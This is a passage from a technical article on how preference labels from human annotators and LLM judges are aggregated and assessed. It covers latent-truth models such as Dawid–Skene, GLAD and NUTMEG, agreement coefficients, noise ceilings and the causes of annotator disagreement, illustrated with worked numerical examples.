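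All of this depends on independent errors, an assumption that Ibrahim and colleagues call debatable. It is especially doubtful for language models, which tend to make the same errors because they share pretraining data and model families, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. Suppose nine LLM judges, each 80% accurate, all pick the same response. If their errors were independent, the odds that they are right would be 4⁹ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine correlated judges are worth about two independent votes, which would cut the odds to 16 to 1. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy is zero whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong, so looking for split votes won't reveal an error that all the judges share.

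### Adding item difficulty

The basic model has no term for difficulty, so equally careful annotators can get different accuracies. In the random-slips version of the worked example, once there were enough votes to settle the labels, someone who labelled only the 55–45 comparisons would get an accuracy of about 55%, while an equally careful person who labelled only the 95–5 ones would get 95%. Huang, Zong and colleagues argue that an annotator who happened to get many ambiguous comparisons is not unfairly penalised, because the algorithm estimates reliability and correct labels together, but this example shows that their claim is only partly true.

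GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", addresses this. It gives each annotator one ability number and each item one number for how easy it is, and sets

P(annotator is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

With everyone's ability set to 1, ease values of 2.94, 0.85 and 0.20 reproduce the 95%, 70% and 55% vote shares. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD assumes symmetric errors, so it can't represent a bias towards the first response. GLAD also assumes one correct label, so it treats a 55–45 split as a hard question that 45% of people got wrong, even if the question has no single right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which models the links between judges directly, notes that most extensions in this family also assume conditional independence.

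### What happens to a consistent minority

GLAD can't fit the two-groups version of the example, in which 70% of people always prefer A on the 250 split comparisons and 30% always prefer B. Members of the smaller group agree with everyone else on the 600 clear comparisons, so their single ability number must be high, but a high number is inconsistent with always choosing the "wrong" response on the 250 split ones.

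The Dawid–Skene model can't fit it properly either, but it will still return an answer. Suppose there are enough votes for the fit to take the population majority as the truth on every comparison. The mismatch rates worked out earlier for the two groups, 9.75% and 34.75%, then become estimates of competence: members of the larger group appear 90.25% accurate and members of the smaller group 65.25% accurate. The weights of their votes are

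ln(0.9025 / 0.0975) ≈ 2.23 and ln(0.6525 / 0.3475) ≈ 0.63

so one vote from the larger group outweighs three from the smaller one.

Any two members of the smaller group agree on 86.9% of comparisons, the same rate as in the larger group, so their consistency does not justify the lower accuracy. If we instead declared B correct on the 250 comparisons, the two groups' accuracies would swap. The first solution fits better because the larger group casts more votes. A developer who hired mostly people who like short answers would get B as the correct label and an estimated accuracy of 65.25% for the people who like long answers.

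Weighting brings the labels closer to the population majority, which is useful to a developer who wants the majority's preference. With panels of three, a simple majority vote picks B on one of the 250 comparisons 21.6% of the time. The weighted vote picks B only when all three panellists are from the smaller group, which happens 2.7% of the time. The problem is how much confidence the model assigns to the labels. If a panel of ten contains seven people from the larger group and three from the smaller one, the model puts the probability that A is wrong at about one in a million, even though 30% of people prefer B.

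The votes do contain a warning that the model is wrong. Once we have the accuracies, we can calculate how often each pair of annotators ought to agree if their errors are independent, and compare that with how often they do:

| Pair of annotators | Actual agreement | Agreement implied by the fitted accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the larger group | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| One from each group | 61.9% | 62.3% |
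| Two from the smaller group | 86.9% | 54.7% |

People who were merely careless would not agree with each other this often. A developer who looks only at the estimated accuracies would miss this agreement and might dismiss the smaller group as poor annotators.

### The DICES safety data

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on real disagreement in Google Research's two DICES datasets, where large pools of raters judged conversations safe or unsafe. The first dataset has 990 conversations with 58 to 75 ratings each. The second has 350 conversations, and nearly all of its 123 raters judged nearly every conversation, so sparse data can't explain a poor result there. Kohli drew random subsets of 3 to 20 ratings per conversation, fitted the model to them, and compared its output with the full pool's vote shares.

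The model gave one label a probability above 99% on 92% of the conversations in the first dataset and 98% in the second. On the second dataset, with ten ratings per conversation, the KL divergence from the full pool's vote shares was 4.29 for the model and 0.32 for a plain count of the same ten votes. The plain count was also much better at identifying which conversations people disagreed about.

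According to Kohli, the model concentrated its probability on "unsafe" because it treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The estimated confusion matrices support this. The model estimated that raters were right 78–83% of the time when the true label was "unsafe", but only 50–61% of the time, close to guessing, when it was "safe". It seems unlikely that the same people could recognise unsafe conversations fairly well and be nearly unable to recognise safe ones. A simpler explanation is that raters had disagreed about many of the conversations the model categorised as "safe".

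Kohli points out that the comparison uses raw vote shares as the standard, so anyone who believes there is a truer answer behind the votes would object that it penalises the model for trying to infer that answer. The objection is fair, and the test doesn't show that the model picked the wrong label for any conversation. But it does show that the model's probabilities can't be used to estimate how many people hold each view.

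### Correcting for an imperfect reference

The single-truth assumption also offers a shortcut for audits. Suppose the labels under audit have a true error rate e, and the reference annotators have an error rate h. With two possible labels, a label and its reference differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the mismatch rate is m = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e), which gives

e = (m − h) / (1 − 2h)

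With a mismatch rate of 20% and a reference error rate of 10%, the true error rate is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. The rest of the mismatch comes from errors in the reference.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a more general form of this correction, from a 1978 method for imperfect screening tests. They estimate a model's accuracy on exam questions from an LLM judge's verdicts, after measuring how often the judge accepts right answers and wrong ones. The correction divides by the gap between those two rates, so a small gap magnifies sampling error. In the simple formula, the gap is 1 − 2h, so at h = 30% the division makes the margin of error 2.5 times as wide. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the method needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even though the comparison left out the cost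 of running the judge.

MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so the judge's error rates can be measured. Without one, a developer working with preference labels would have to infer h from how often annotators disagree with each other. If two annotators each err independently at rate h, they disagree with probability 2h(1 − h). InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on 27.4% of comparisons, which would imply that h is about 16%. But this estimate counts every difference in taste as an error and assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. In the random-slips version of the worked example, people disagree 23.6% of the time, which implies an h of 13.7%, but the real figure is 17.25%. With h set to 13.7%, the formula for the labels' error rate gives 4.9% for labels that have no errors.

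Shared errors do more damage. If c is the probability that the label and the reference are both wrong, then in general

e = m − h + 2c

The simple correction assumes that c = eh. Suppose again that m is 20% and h is 10%, but that the AI labeller and the human annotators both favour fluent answers, so that half of the annotators' errors are on comparisons that the AI also gets wrong. Then c is 5% and the true error rate is 20%, while the correction gives 12.5%. Without any assumption about c, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, because matching labels don't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

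Stable disagreement causes a different problem. In the two-groups version, labels that follow the population majority differ from a random person's preference 17.25% of the time, and a random person differs from the majority at the same rate, so the corrected error rate is zero. This is right if the majority's preference is the truth, but it leaves out that members of the smaller group would reject 34.75% of the labels.

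### Telling slips from stable dissent

To choose between these models, a developer needs to know whether dissenting votes are slips or settled preferences, and that depends on how the votes were collected. On the 250 split comparisons, the two versions of the worked example predict the following:

| What the developer observes | Random slips | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per comparison | 30% of votes go to the less popular response | 30% of votes go to the less popular response |
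| The same person judges a comparison twice | Same answer 58% of the time | Same answer 100% of the time |
| Two people judge many of the same comparisons | Every pair agrees 58% of the time | Pairs agree 100% of the time within a group and never across groups |

With one vote per comparison, an accidental vote and a sincere minority preference look the same in the data, and collecting more comparisons would not change that. The developer can't see the 30% either, because a single vote doesn't show which response is more popular. Knowing who cast each vote helps only if something connects the comparisons, such as response length. The developer could then notice that some annotators nearly always choose the shorter response.

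Repeated votes measure slips directly, as long as people don't remember their first answer. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that annotators are inconsistent about a quarter of the time. If slips were independent and equally likely on every item, that would mean about 15% of answers were slips. That is too many to treat all disagreement as sincere, but it would not account for all of a 30% dissenting vote.

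Votes by different annotators on the same comparisons separate the groups. Two annotators who both voted on 50 of the split comparisons would agree on about 29 of them in one version and on either all 50 or none in the other.

### A hidden distribution for each item

*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) drops the assumption of a single correct label. In its model, each item has its own distribution of opinions. Each time an annotator looks at an item, the model draws a subjective label from that distribution, which the annotator may misreport.

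They illustrate the difference with 210 workers who are each known to be 80% accurate. On a new item, 110 vote for label 1 and 100 for label 0. Under the single-truth assumption, the ten-vote lead gives odds of 4¹⁰ to 1 that label 1 is correct, so it is almost certain that all 100 workers who chose label 0 made a mistake. Under the distribution assumption, the best estimate is that about 54% of people sincerely favor label 1. This estimate comes from applying the correction for reference error to the vote share: (0.524 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 0.54.

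Fedorova and colleagues also prove that the single-truth probability is not a consistent estimate of the vote share. When opinion is split, it generally goes to 0 or 1 as votes accumulate, while the distribution model's estimate goes to the true share. On seven real datasets with reference answers, the single-truth version of Dawid–Skene picked the right label more often on four and the distribution version on three. The distribution version's probabilities were better on six of the seven, by a measure that heavily penalises confident errors.

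The 54% figure depends on knowing that workers are 80% accurate, which Fedorova and colleagues assume is known from a long record on other tasks. If accuracy is unknown, the model can't separate mistakes from sincere dissent without extra evidence. The model also draws each opinion anew, so it estimates how many people dissent on an item but not whether the same people dissent every time.

Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, take a step towards that by clustering items and annotators at the same time. Each combination of an item cluster and an annotator cluster has its own distribution of labels. This structure fits the two-groups example exactly. On the 250 split comparisons, the share choosing A is 100% in one annotator cluster and 0% in the other, and averaging by cluster size gives the population's 70%. The goal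 is to estimate the distribution of opinion in the whole population. The researchers note that three to ten annotators can usually identify the most common label but are far too few to estimate a distribution reliably for a single item, so they use clustering to pool similar items.

### A separate truth for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) keeps the idea of a correct label but allows one for each subpopulation. The developer must say which group each annotator belongs to. For each item, an annotator either gives the group's correct label or "spams", which means answering from personal habit regardless of the item. The model jointly estimates each group's correct labels and each annotator's rate of spamming. With the right groups, it would return A for the larger group and B for the smaller one on the 250 split comparisons, and would rate both groups as careful.

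The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five votes each. They then varied how often the groups really disagreed. The Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods recovered the majority's labels well, but did worse on the minority's labels as real disagreement increased. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of each annotator's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar single-truth model.

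Small groups need many more votes. NUTMEG needed five votes per item to reach 92% accuracy on the labels of a group that made up 30% of annotators, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. Much of this difference comes from sampling, since five random annotators include nobody from the smaller group 59% of the time.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of the groups' politeness ratings. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others, which suggests that people's disagreements did not match those demographic groups. The main weakness of the approach for preference labels is that it depends on choosing groups that match the disagreement. If annotators split over whether they like short answers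 and the developer groups them by age, the model will still treat much of the sincere disagreement as spam. The model also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried, so on the 55–45 comparisons, where both groups are internally divided, 45% of each group would look careless.

### Inferring a consensus from single votes

Many preference datasets have one label per comparison, which rules out most of these methods. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by using the language model in training as a second opinion. Their method, also called Latent Collective Preference Optimization, assumes that each comparison has an underlying noise-free preference and that a recorded label either matches it or is corrupted. If p is the language model's current probability that the recorded winner is better, and η is the annotator's reliability, the probability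 that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The algorithm then trains the language model with these probabilities as weights, resets η to the average w of the annotator's labels, and repeats. With η at 0.9, a label to which the language model assigns a 30% probability keeps a weight of 0.79. If the model becomes more confident and that probability drops to 5%, the weight falls to 0.32. Training moves the model's probability towards the weight, so it still pushes towards the annotator's choice at 5%, but about half as hard as at 30%.

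This works well if the unusual labels are errors. Cao and colleagues added artificial noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. With the Mistral 7B model, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by an LLM, from 28.5% to 35.5%.

The method still doesn't solve the problem of telling mistakes from real disagreement. The proof that it recovers true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities already match people's real preferences. Without that assumption, a 70% vote share could come from people who all agree but label with a reliability of 0.7, or from people who split 70 to 30 and label with a reliability of 1. The datasets in the main experiments did not record who made each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator and could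 not use individuals' voting patterns to detect a stable minority. The result also depended on the starting value of η, falling from 35.5% to 30.9% when η began at 0.99 instead of 0.9.

Cao and colleagues justify the approach partly with an estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Ordinary disagreement, like that among InstructGPT's contractors, could produce a figure in that range even if few pairs were corrupted.

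### Where one correct label is the right assumption

The single-truth assumption is still right for some comparisons. If one response adds up a column of figures correctly and the other doesn't, or one program passes its tests and the other crashes, a vote for the worse one is an error no matter how many people vote the same way. The Dawid–Skene model did badly in Kohli's experiment, but Kohli still calls it the right tool when disagreement reflects annotator error. Modelling such votes as a distribution of opinions would preserve mistakes that a developer ought to remove.

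Unlike a vote count, the model can also overrule a majority. In the earlier drug dosage example, two of three annotators preferred a fluent response with the wrong number. Suppose the model estimates from past votes that those two are each 70% accurate and the third is 95% accurate. It then gives the third annotator's choice a 78% probability of being correct. The method fails if most annotators share the same misconception, because it estimates accuracy from agreement. For checkable comparisons, a developer can reduce this reliance on agreement by mixing in some with known answers, which measures accuracy directly.

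Preference datasets usually mix checkable comparisons with matters of taste. If a model gives each annotator a single accuracy, their votes on one kind affect how much their votes count on the other. On the 600 clear comparisons in the worked example, both groups are right 95% of the time, which would justify a weight of 2.94 for every vote. Fitting the model to all 1,000 comparisons gives the smaller group's votes a weight of 0.63 on every comparison. If the 600 were about drug dosages, the developer would be giving less weight to good medical judgement because the annotators who have it prefer short answers. Fitting the model only to the checkable comparisons would avoid this.

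## What reliability coefficients show

Most teams that collect several votes per comparison report a reliability coefficient instead of fitting a latent truth model. The coefficient is a single number that measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. Readers tend to treat a high value as evidence that the labels are good, and some methods convert the coefficient directly into an error rate.

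### Kappa and alpha

Two people who choose between two responses by flipping coins will agree half the time, so a raw agreement of 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, puts chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement between two annotators. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but chose labels without regard to the item. When the responses appear in random order and nobody favours a position, the labels "first" and "second" are equally common, so Pₑ is 0.5. In the worked example, two people agree on 76.4% of comparisons, so κ = (0.764 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

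Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. Its quadratic form is

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of steps on the scale, Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first annotator put on step i and the second on step j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. On a six-step scale, a one-step difference counts 1/25 as much as a five-step difference.

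Quadratic kappa suits essay grades better than preferences. Suppose annotators compare responses on a six-step scale from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). Two annotators each use all six steps equally often, but on every comparison they choose different steps from the same pair: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6. Their quadratic kappa is 0.83 because they always differ by only one step. But 3 favors Response 1 and 4 favors Response 2, so they disagree about which response is better on a third of the comparisons, and their kappa for the winner alone is 0.33.

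Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. For unordered labels the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't; for ratings it can be the squared difference. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), alpha is popular because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. This helps when each comparison goes to a different handful of people.

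Kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies to compute chance agreement, while alpha pools them. If one annotator picks the first response 70% of the time, another picks it 30% of the time, and they agree on 60% of comparisons, then kappa is 0.31 and alpha is about 0.20. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend the pooled version for judging a dataset, because most items in a large dataset have only one person's label and the user wants to know whether someone else would have given the same one. They add that the two coefficients usually differ little.

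### When one label is much more common

Chance correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio discuss a dataset in which 95% of items have the same label. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Two of the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded had raw agreement of 88.0% and 88.7% but alphas of 0.73 and 0.39. In the second task, fewer than 14% of labels were positive.

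Some researchers regard these low values as a defect. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI assistants help professionals breach their codes of ethics, uses Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. AC1 subtracts less for chance when one label is much more common than the others. On one set of labels, kappa was 0.545 and AC1 was 0.980. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. When one label is rare, kappa is roughly the probability that if one annotator uses it, the other does too. Annotators who gave every item the common label without looking would have high raw agreement, and a low kappa is a useful warning of this.

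With preference labels, though, the skew can depend entirely on how the developer names the labels. If the labels in the worked example are "first" and "second", kappa is 0.53. Suppose the developer instead records which of two models wrote the preferred response, and the more popular response always came from the newer model. Then 82.75% of votes have the same label, chance agreement is 71.5% and kappa falls to 0.17, while AC1 rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The votes are the same in both cases, so a kappa for preference labels is hard to interpret unless we know what the labels were.

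### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers commonly use two sets of thresholds. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch divided kappa into bands, calling 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and medical researchers adopted them. Researchers in language processing mostly follow a stricter rule from content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), under which values above 0.8 are good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) proposed borrowing kappa from content analysis, and language processing researchers adopted the thresholds along with it.

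The 0.8 figure comes from a remark Klaus Krippendorff made in 1980. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) explain in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that he had noticed correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when the coding's reliability was below 0.8. His remark was about a particular use of the data, not about what fraction of labels is correct. Krippendorff was also tentative about 0.67, and later called even 0.8 a low standard. Artstein and Poesio describe deciding how much agreement is enough as "little more than a black art".

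The worked example's 0.53 would be "moderate" to a medical researcher and too low even for tentative conclusions to a content analyst.

### Converting agreement into an error rate

The correction for an imperfect reference used the same conversion from agreement to error rate. If each item has one correct label and every annotator errs independently at the same rate e, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so the 76.4% agreement in the worked example implies an e of 13.7%. When the two labels are equally common, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so e = (1 − √κ) / 2. A kappa of 0.8 then corresponds to an error rate of 5.3%, and a kappa of 0.67 to 9.1%.

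*When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the conversion to any number of labels and uses it to adjust training for noisy data. The paper assumes that annotators all have the same pattern of errors, are each right more than half the time, make errors that are independent given the true label, and confuse labels symmetrically. The developer must also know how common each true label is. The conversion is correct under these assumptions, but agreement figures alone give little evidence of whether the assumptions hold.

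In the worked example, agreement is the same in both versions, so the formula estimates a slip rate of 13.7% for each. This is too low for the random-slips version, where the true rate is 17.25%. The formula always underestimates the rate when slips cause all the disagreement and are more common on some comparisons than on others. In the two-groups version, nobody slips on the 250 split comparisons. If all the dissent on the other 750 is carelessness, the true rate is 9.75%, and the estimate is too high.

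*TripScore*, a 2025 project on AI travel planning, converts an average agreement of 71.7% on three-way labels into an annotator accuracy of 83.9%. It checks the conversion by using that accuracy to predict how often three annotators should all agree. With only two labels, this check would always pass, because three people are unanimous with probability 1 minus one and a half times the rate at which two people disagree, whatever the cause of the disagreement. With four people the check can fail, but it is a weak test. In the worked example, the formula predicts that four people will be unanimous on 55.5% of comparisons, and the true figure is 57.1%.

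### Agreement within and between groups

A coefficient averaged over all annotators can't distinguish the two versions of the example either. Splitting the annotators by group does:

| Pair of annotators | Random slips | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any two people | 76.4% agreement, κ = 0.53 | 76.4% agreement, κ = 0.53 |
| Two from the same group | 76.4%, κ = 0.53 | 86.9%, κ = 0.74 |
| One from each group | 76.4%, κ = 0.53 | 61.9%, κ = 0.24 |

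Dividing the between-group kappa by the within-group kappa gives a ratio that equals 1 when people from different groups agree as well as their own consistency allows. (If the groups had different internal kappas, we would divide by the square root of their product.) Here the ratio is 0.24 / 0.74, or about 0.32, which rules out carelessness as the main explanation of the disagreement.

Researchers have proposed related analyses, but few datasets report them. James cites a 2021 proposal by Wong and colleagues to judge agreement against replications of the same annotation task instead of fixed thresholds. James also recommends that researchers look for systematic disagreement between subgroups. Artstein, in a later chapter, warns that a global coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between items, and argues for using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept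 or reject it.

As with NUTMEG, the split only helps if the groups match the disagreement. Suppose the developer divides the annotators by age, and 40% of the younger half and 20% of the older half like short answers. The average kappa is then 0.54 within the age groups and 0.52 between them. The small gap reflects the small effect of age, but it could mislead the developer into treating the disagreement as noise, when much of it comes from differing preferences about length.

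### Why the pattern matters more than the amount

Reidsma and Carletta tested how different kinds of disagreement affect a machine learning system. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels so they could measure both real and apparent accuracy. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between the items' features and their labels.

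When the label errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score indicated. It did not learn these errors because they had no pattern, and some of its correct answers were counted as wrong because the test labels contained errors too. This was true even when kappa was very low.

The result reversed when the simulated annotators overused one of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, repeating the annotators' errors counted as correct. With a very strong relationship between features and labels, apparent accuracy exceeded real accuracy once kappa fell below about 0.55. With a weak relationship, this could happen even when kappa was above 0.8, the level that many researchers accept without further scrutiny.

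So data with a low kappa may be fine to train on, while a model trained on data with an acceptable kappa may learn the annotators' bias without the test data revealing it. For preference labels, a shared liking for long answers could have the same effect as the overused label.

Artstein and Poesio replied in the same year. They accepted that agreement coefficients are poor predictors of whether a model can learn from the data, but argued that the coefficients are meant to test whether the labels capture something that different people can observe. A model's success in learning from the labels doesn't show this, because a model can also learn a meaningless pattern. This is a good reason to keep measuring agreement, but it doesn't justify using the 0.8 threshold to test training data. Nor does it refute Reidsma and Carletta's main recommendation, which is to examine what form the disagreement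 takes.

Their proposed diagnostic, which checks whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree, is harder to apply to preferences. With only two possible labels, the labels on those items are always related, since one person must have chosen A and the other B. A developer can instead check whether a feature of the responses, such as length, predicts who chose which response. In the two-groups version, consider a pair with one person from each group. If length is unrelated to their disagreements outside the 250 split comparisons, the person who likes short answers would choose the shorter response in about 83% of all their disagreements. If the disagreements were random slips, the figure would be 50%.

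### What averaging more people achieves

Adding annotators reduces the effect of individual slips. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, meaning the correlation we would expect between two people's ratings of the same items, the reliability of an average over k people is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single-rater reliability of 0.268, which is poor, rises to 0.59 with four raters and 0.88 with twenty. This calculation assumes that the raters err independently. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, shows what can happen when they don't. With "tie" as a third option, a majority vote of eight AI judges matched the human label only about half the time and did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

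Even with independent raters, averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that half of what raters have in common is a response to quality and the other half is a shared liking for length, unrelated to quality:

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

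The twenty-rater average would pass the usual 0.8 threshold, but more than half of its variation would still be unrelated to quality. Adding more raters would never raise its correlation with quality above 0.71. Reliability measures how reproducible the ratings are, and separate evidence is needed to show that they measure the intended thing, which is called validity. For example, raters told to "always choose the shorter response" would have a kappa close to 1, whether or not the shorter response was better.

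Agreement among AI judges is especially easy to mistake for validity. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two people and five AI models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions. The strongest models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but the models agreed with one of the human annotators at only 0.17 to 0.26. The two people agreed with each other at 0.17, and Mao concludes that the categories had failed regardless of who applied them.

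*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar gap for assessments of legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, three AI judges had an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three people. The judges' correlations with the people's average score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper presents this as evidence that the judges share a pattern of their own. That may be so, but the human average was very noisy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.09 gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect predictor of human opinion would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48.

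That last step uses the general rule that if noise in an average is independent of everything else, no predictor should be expected to have a correlation with that average above √R. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) calls this limit the noise ceiling and applies it to repeated training runs. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, and with 7.4 ratings per image the ceiling was 0.737. The paper's model had a correlation of 0.262 with the ratings, about 35% of that ceiling, so noisy raters explain only part of its poor score.

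### What a "human ceiling" means

Researchers also use human agreement as a ceiling for AI judges. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesized that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a classifier can do. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) follows this reasoning. Its AI judge had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human annotators, while the annotators had an average kappa of 0.724 with each other. The paper concludes that the judge reached 67% of human agreement.

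An AI judge can agree with human labels more often than people agree with each other, however. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that pairs of people agreed on 56.0% of comparisons, while an AI judge matched the human majority on 72.0%. The judge could score higher without having better taste, because either person in a pair can depart from the common view, while a judge that always gives the popular answer never does. Using the majority as the reference also removes many individual departures from the human labels.

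The worked example separates the two effects:

| Who is compared | Agreement with one random person | Agreement with the majority of three random people |
|---|---|---|
| Another random person | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| A labeller that always picks the more popular response | 82.75% | 87.8% |

A fair comparison uses figures from one column. The user-experience paper compares the judge's agreement with a majority to people's agreement with individuals, which are in different columns, and this makes the judge look better. For *STATe-of-Thoughts*, suppose that every comparison had the same vote share and that the majority came from three people. Pairwise agreement of 56% would imply a vote share of about 67% for the more popular response. A labeller that always picked the popular response would match the majority about 75% of the time, and another person would match it about 59% of the time. The AI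 judge's 72% is what we would expect from a good predictor of popular opinion.

A ceiling can also be too high. *TASTE* reports a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, the average share of a five-designer panel that agreed with the panel's majority. This figure is inflated because each designer's own vote counts toward that majority. The reported splits imply that a designer matched the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A small model trained on the dataset reached 61.1%, which is about as good as another designer, although the 74.1% ceiling makes it look well short of human performance.

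The real ceiling for agreement with a random person is the average vote share of the more popular response, which is 82.75% in the worked example. Because this is also an average over people, it can hide differences between groups. In the two-groups version, a labeller that always picks the popular response agrees with members of the smaller group, who are three people in ten, 65.25% of the time. Two members of that group agree with each other 86.9% of the time, so the labeller is a much worse guide to their preferences than someone who shares their taste. It still counts as better than a human annotator by the usual test, because its average agreement is 82.75% and the annotator's is 76.4%.

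## Why annotators disagree about AI responses

In the worked example, a labeller that always picks the more popular response mismatches 17.25% of individual votes, whatever the reason for the dissent. How a developer should respond depends heavily on that reason. Better annotators, or more of them, can help with careless votes, but extra labelling won't remove a lasting difference in taste. Studies of annotators also suggest two explanations that neither version of the example includes. People may understand the task differently, and they may have no settled preference to report.

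### Four sources of disagreement

A slip is a vote that the annotator would take back after a careful reading. An unclear task is one that people can reasonably read in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Stable differences come from tastes or values that a person brings to every comparison, such as a preference for short answers. An annotator may also have no settled preference and choose anyway because the form requires a choice.

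Behavioural scientists have studied that last case since the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

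Each source should leave different traces in the data:

| Source | The same person judges the comparison again | What reduces the disagreement | The person's other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The answer sometimes changes | More time and care | Some are wrong even when one response is obviously better |
| Unclear task | The answer usually stays the same | A more specific prompt or criterion | They fit one reading of the task |
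| Stable taste or values | The answer usually stays the same | Neither of these | They show the same taste on similar comparisons |
| No settled preference | The answer often changes, especially with the wording or order | An option to say "no preference" | They are steady on clear comparisons and erratic on others |

A retest separates stable differences from slips, but an answer can also change because the person never had a view. Suppose that on the 250 split comparisons in the worked example, 40% of people firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. A again gets 70% of the votes, and two random people again agree 58% of the time. On a retest, people would repeat their answer 70% of the time on average, compared with 58% if the split came from random slips and 100% if it came from two groups with stable preferences. Nobody in this third version prefers B, so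 a second model built for the 30% who chose B would not match anyone's preference.

### What people disagree about

The most detailed study of disagreement in preference labels is by Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, who chose the response they preferred or declared a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

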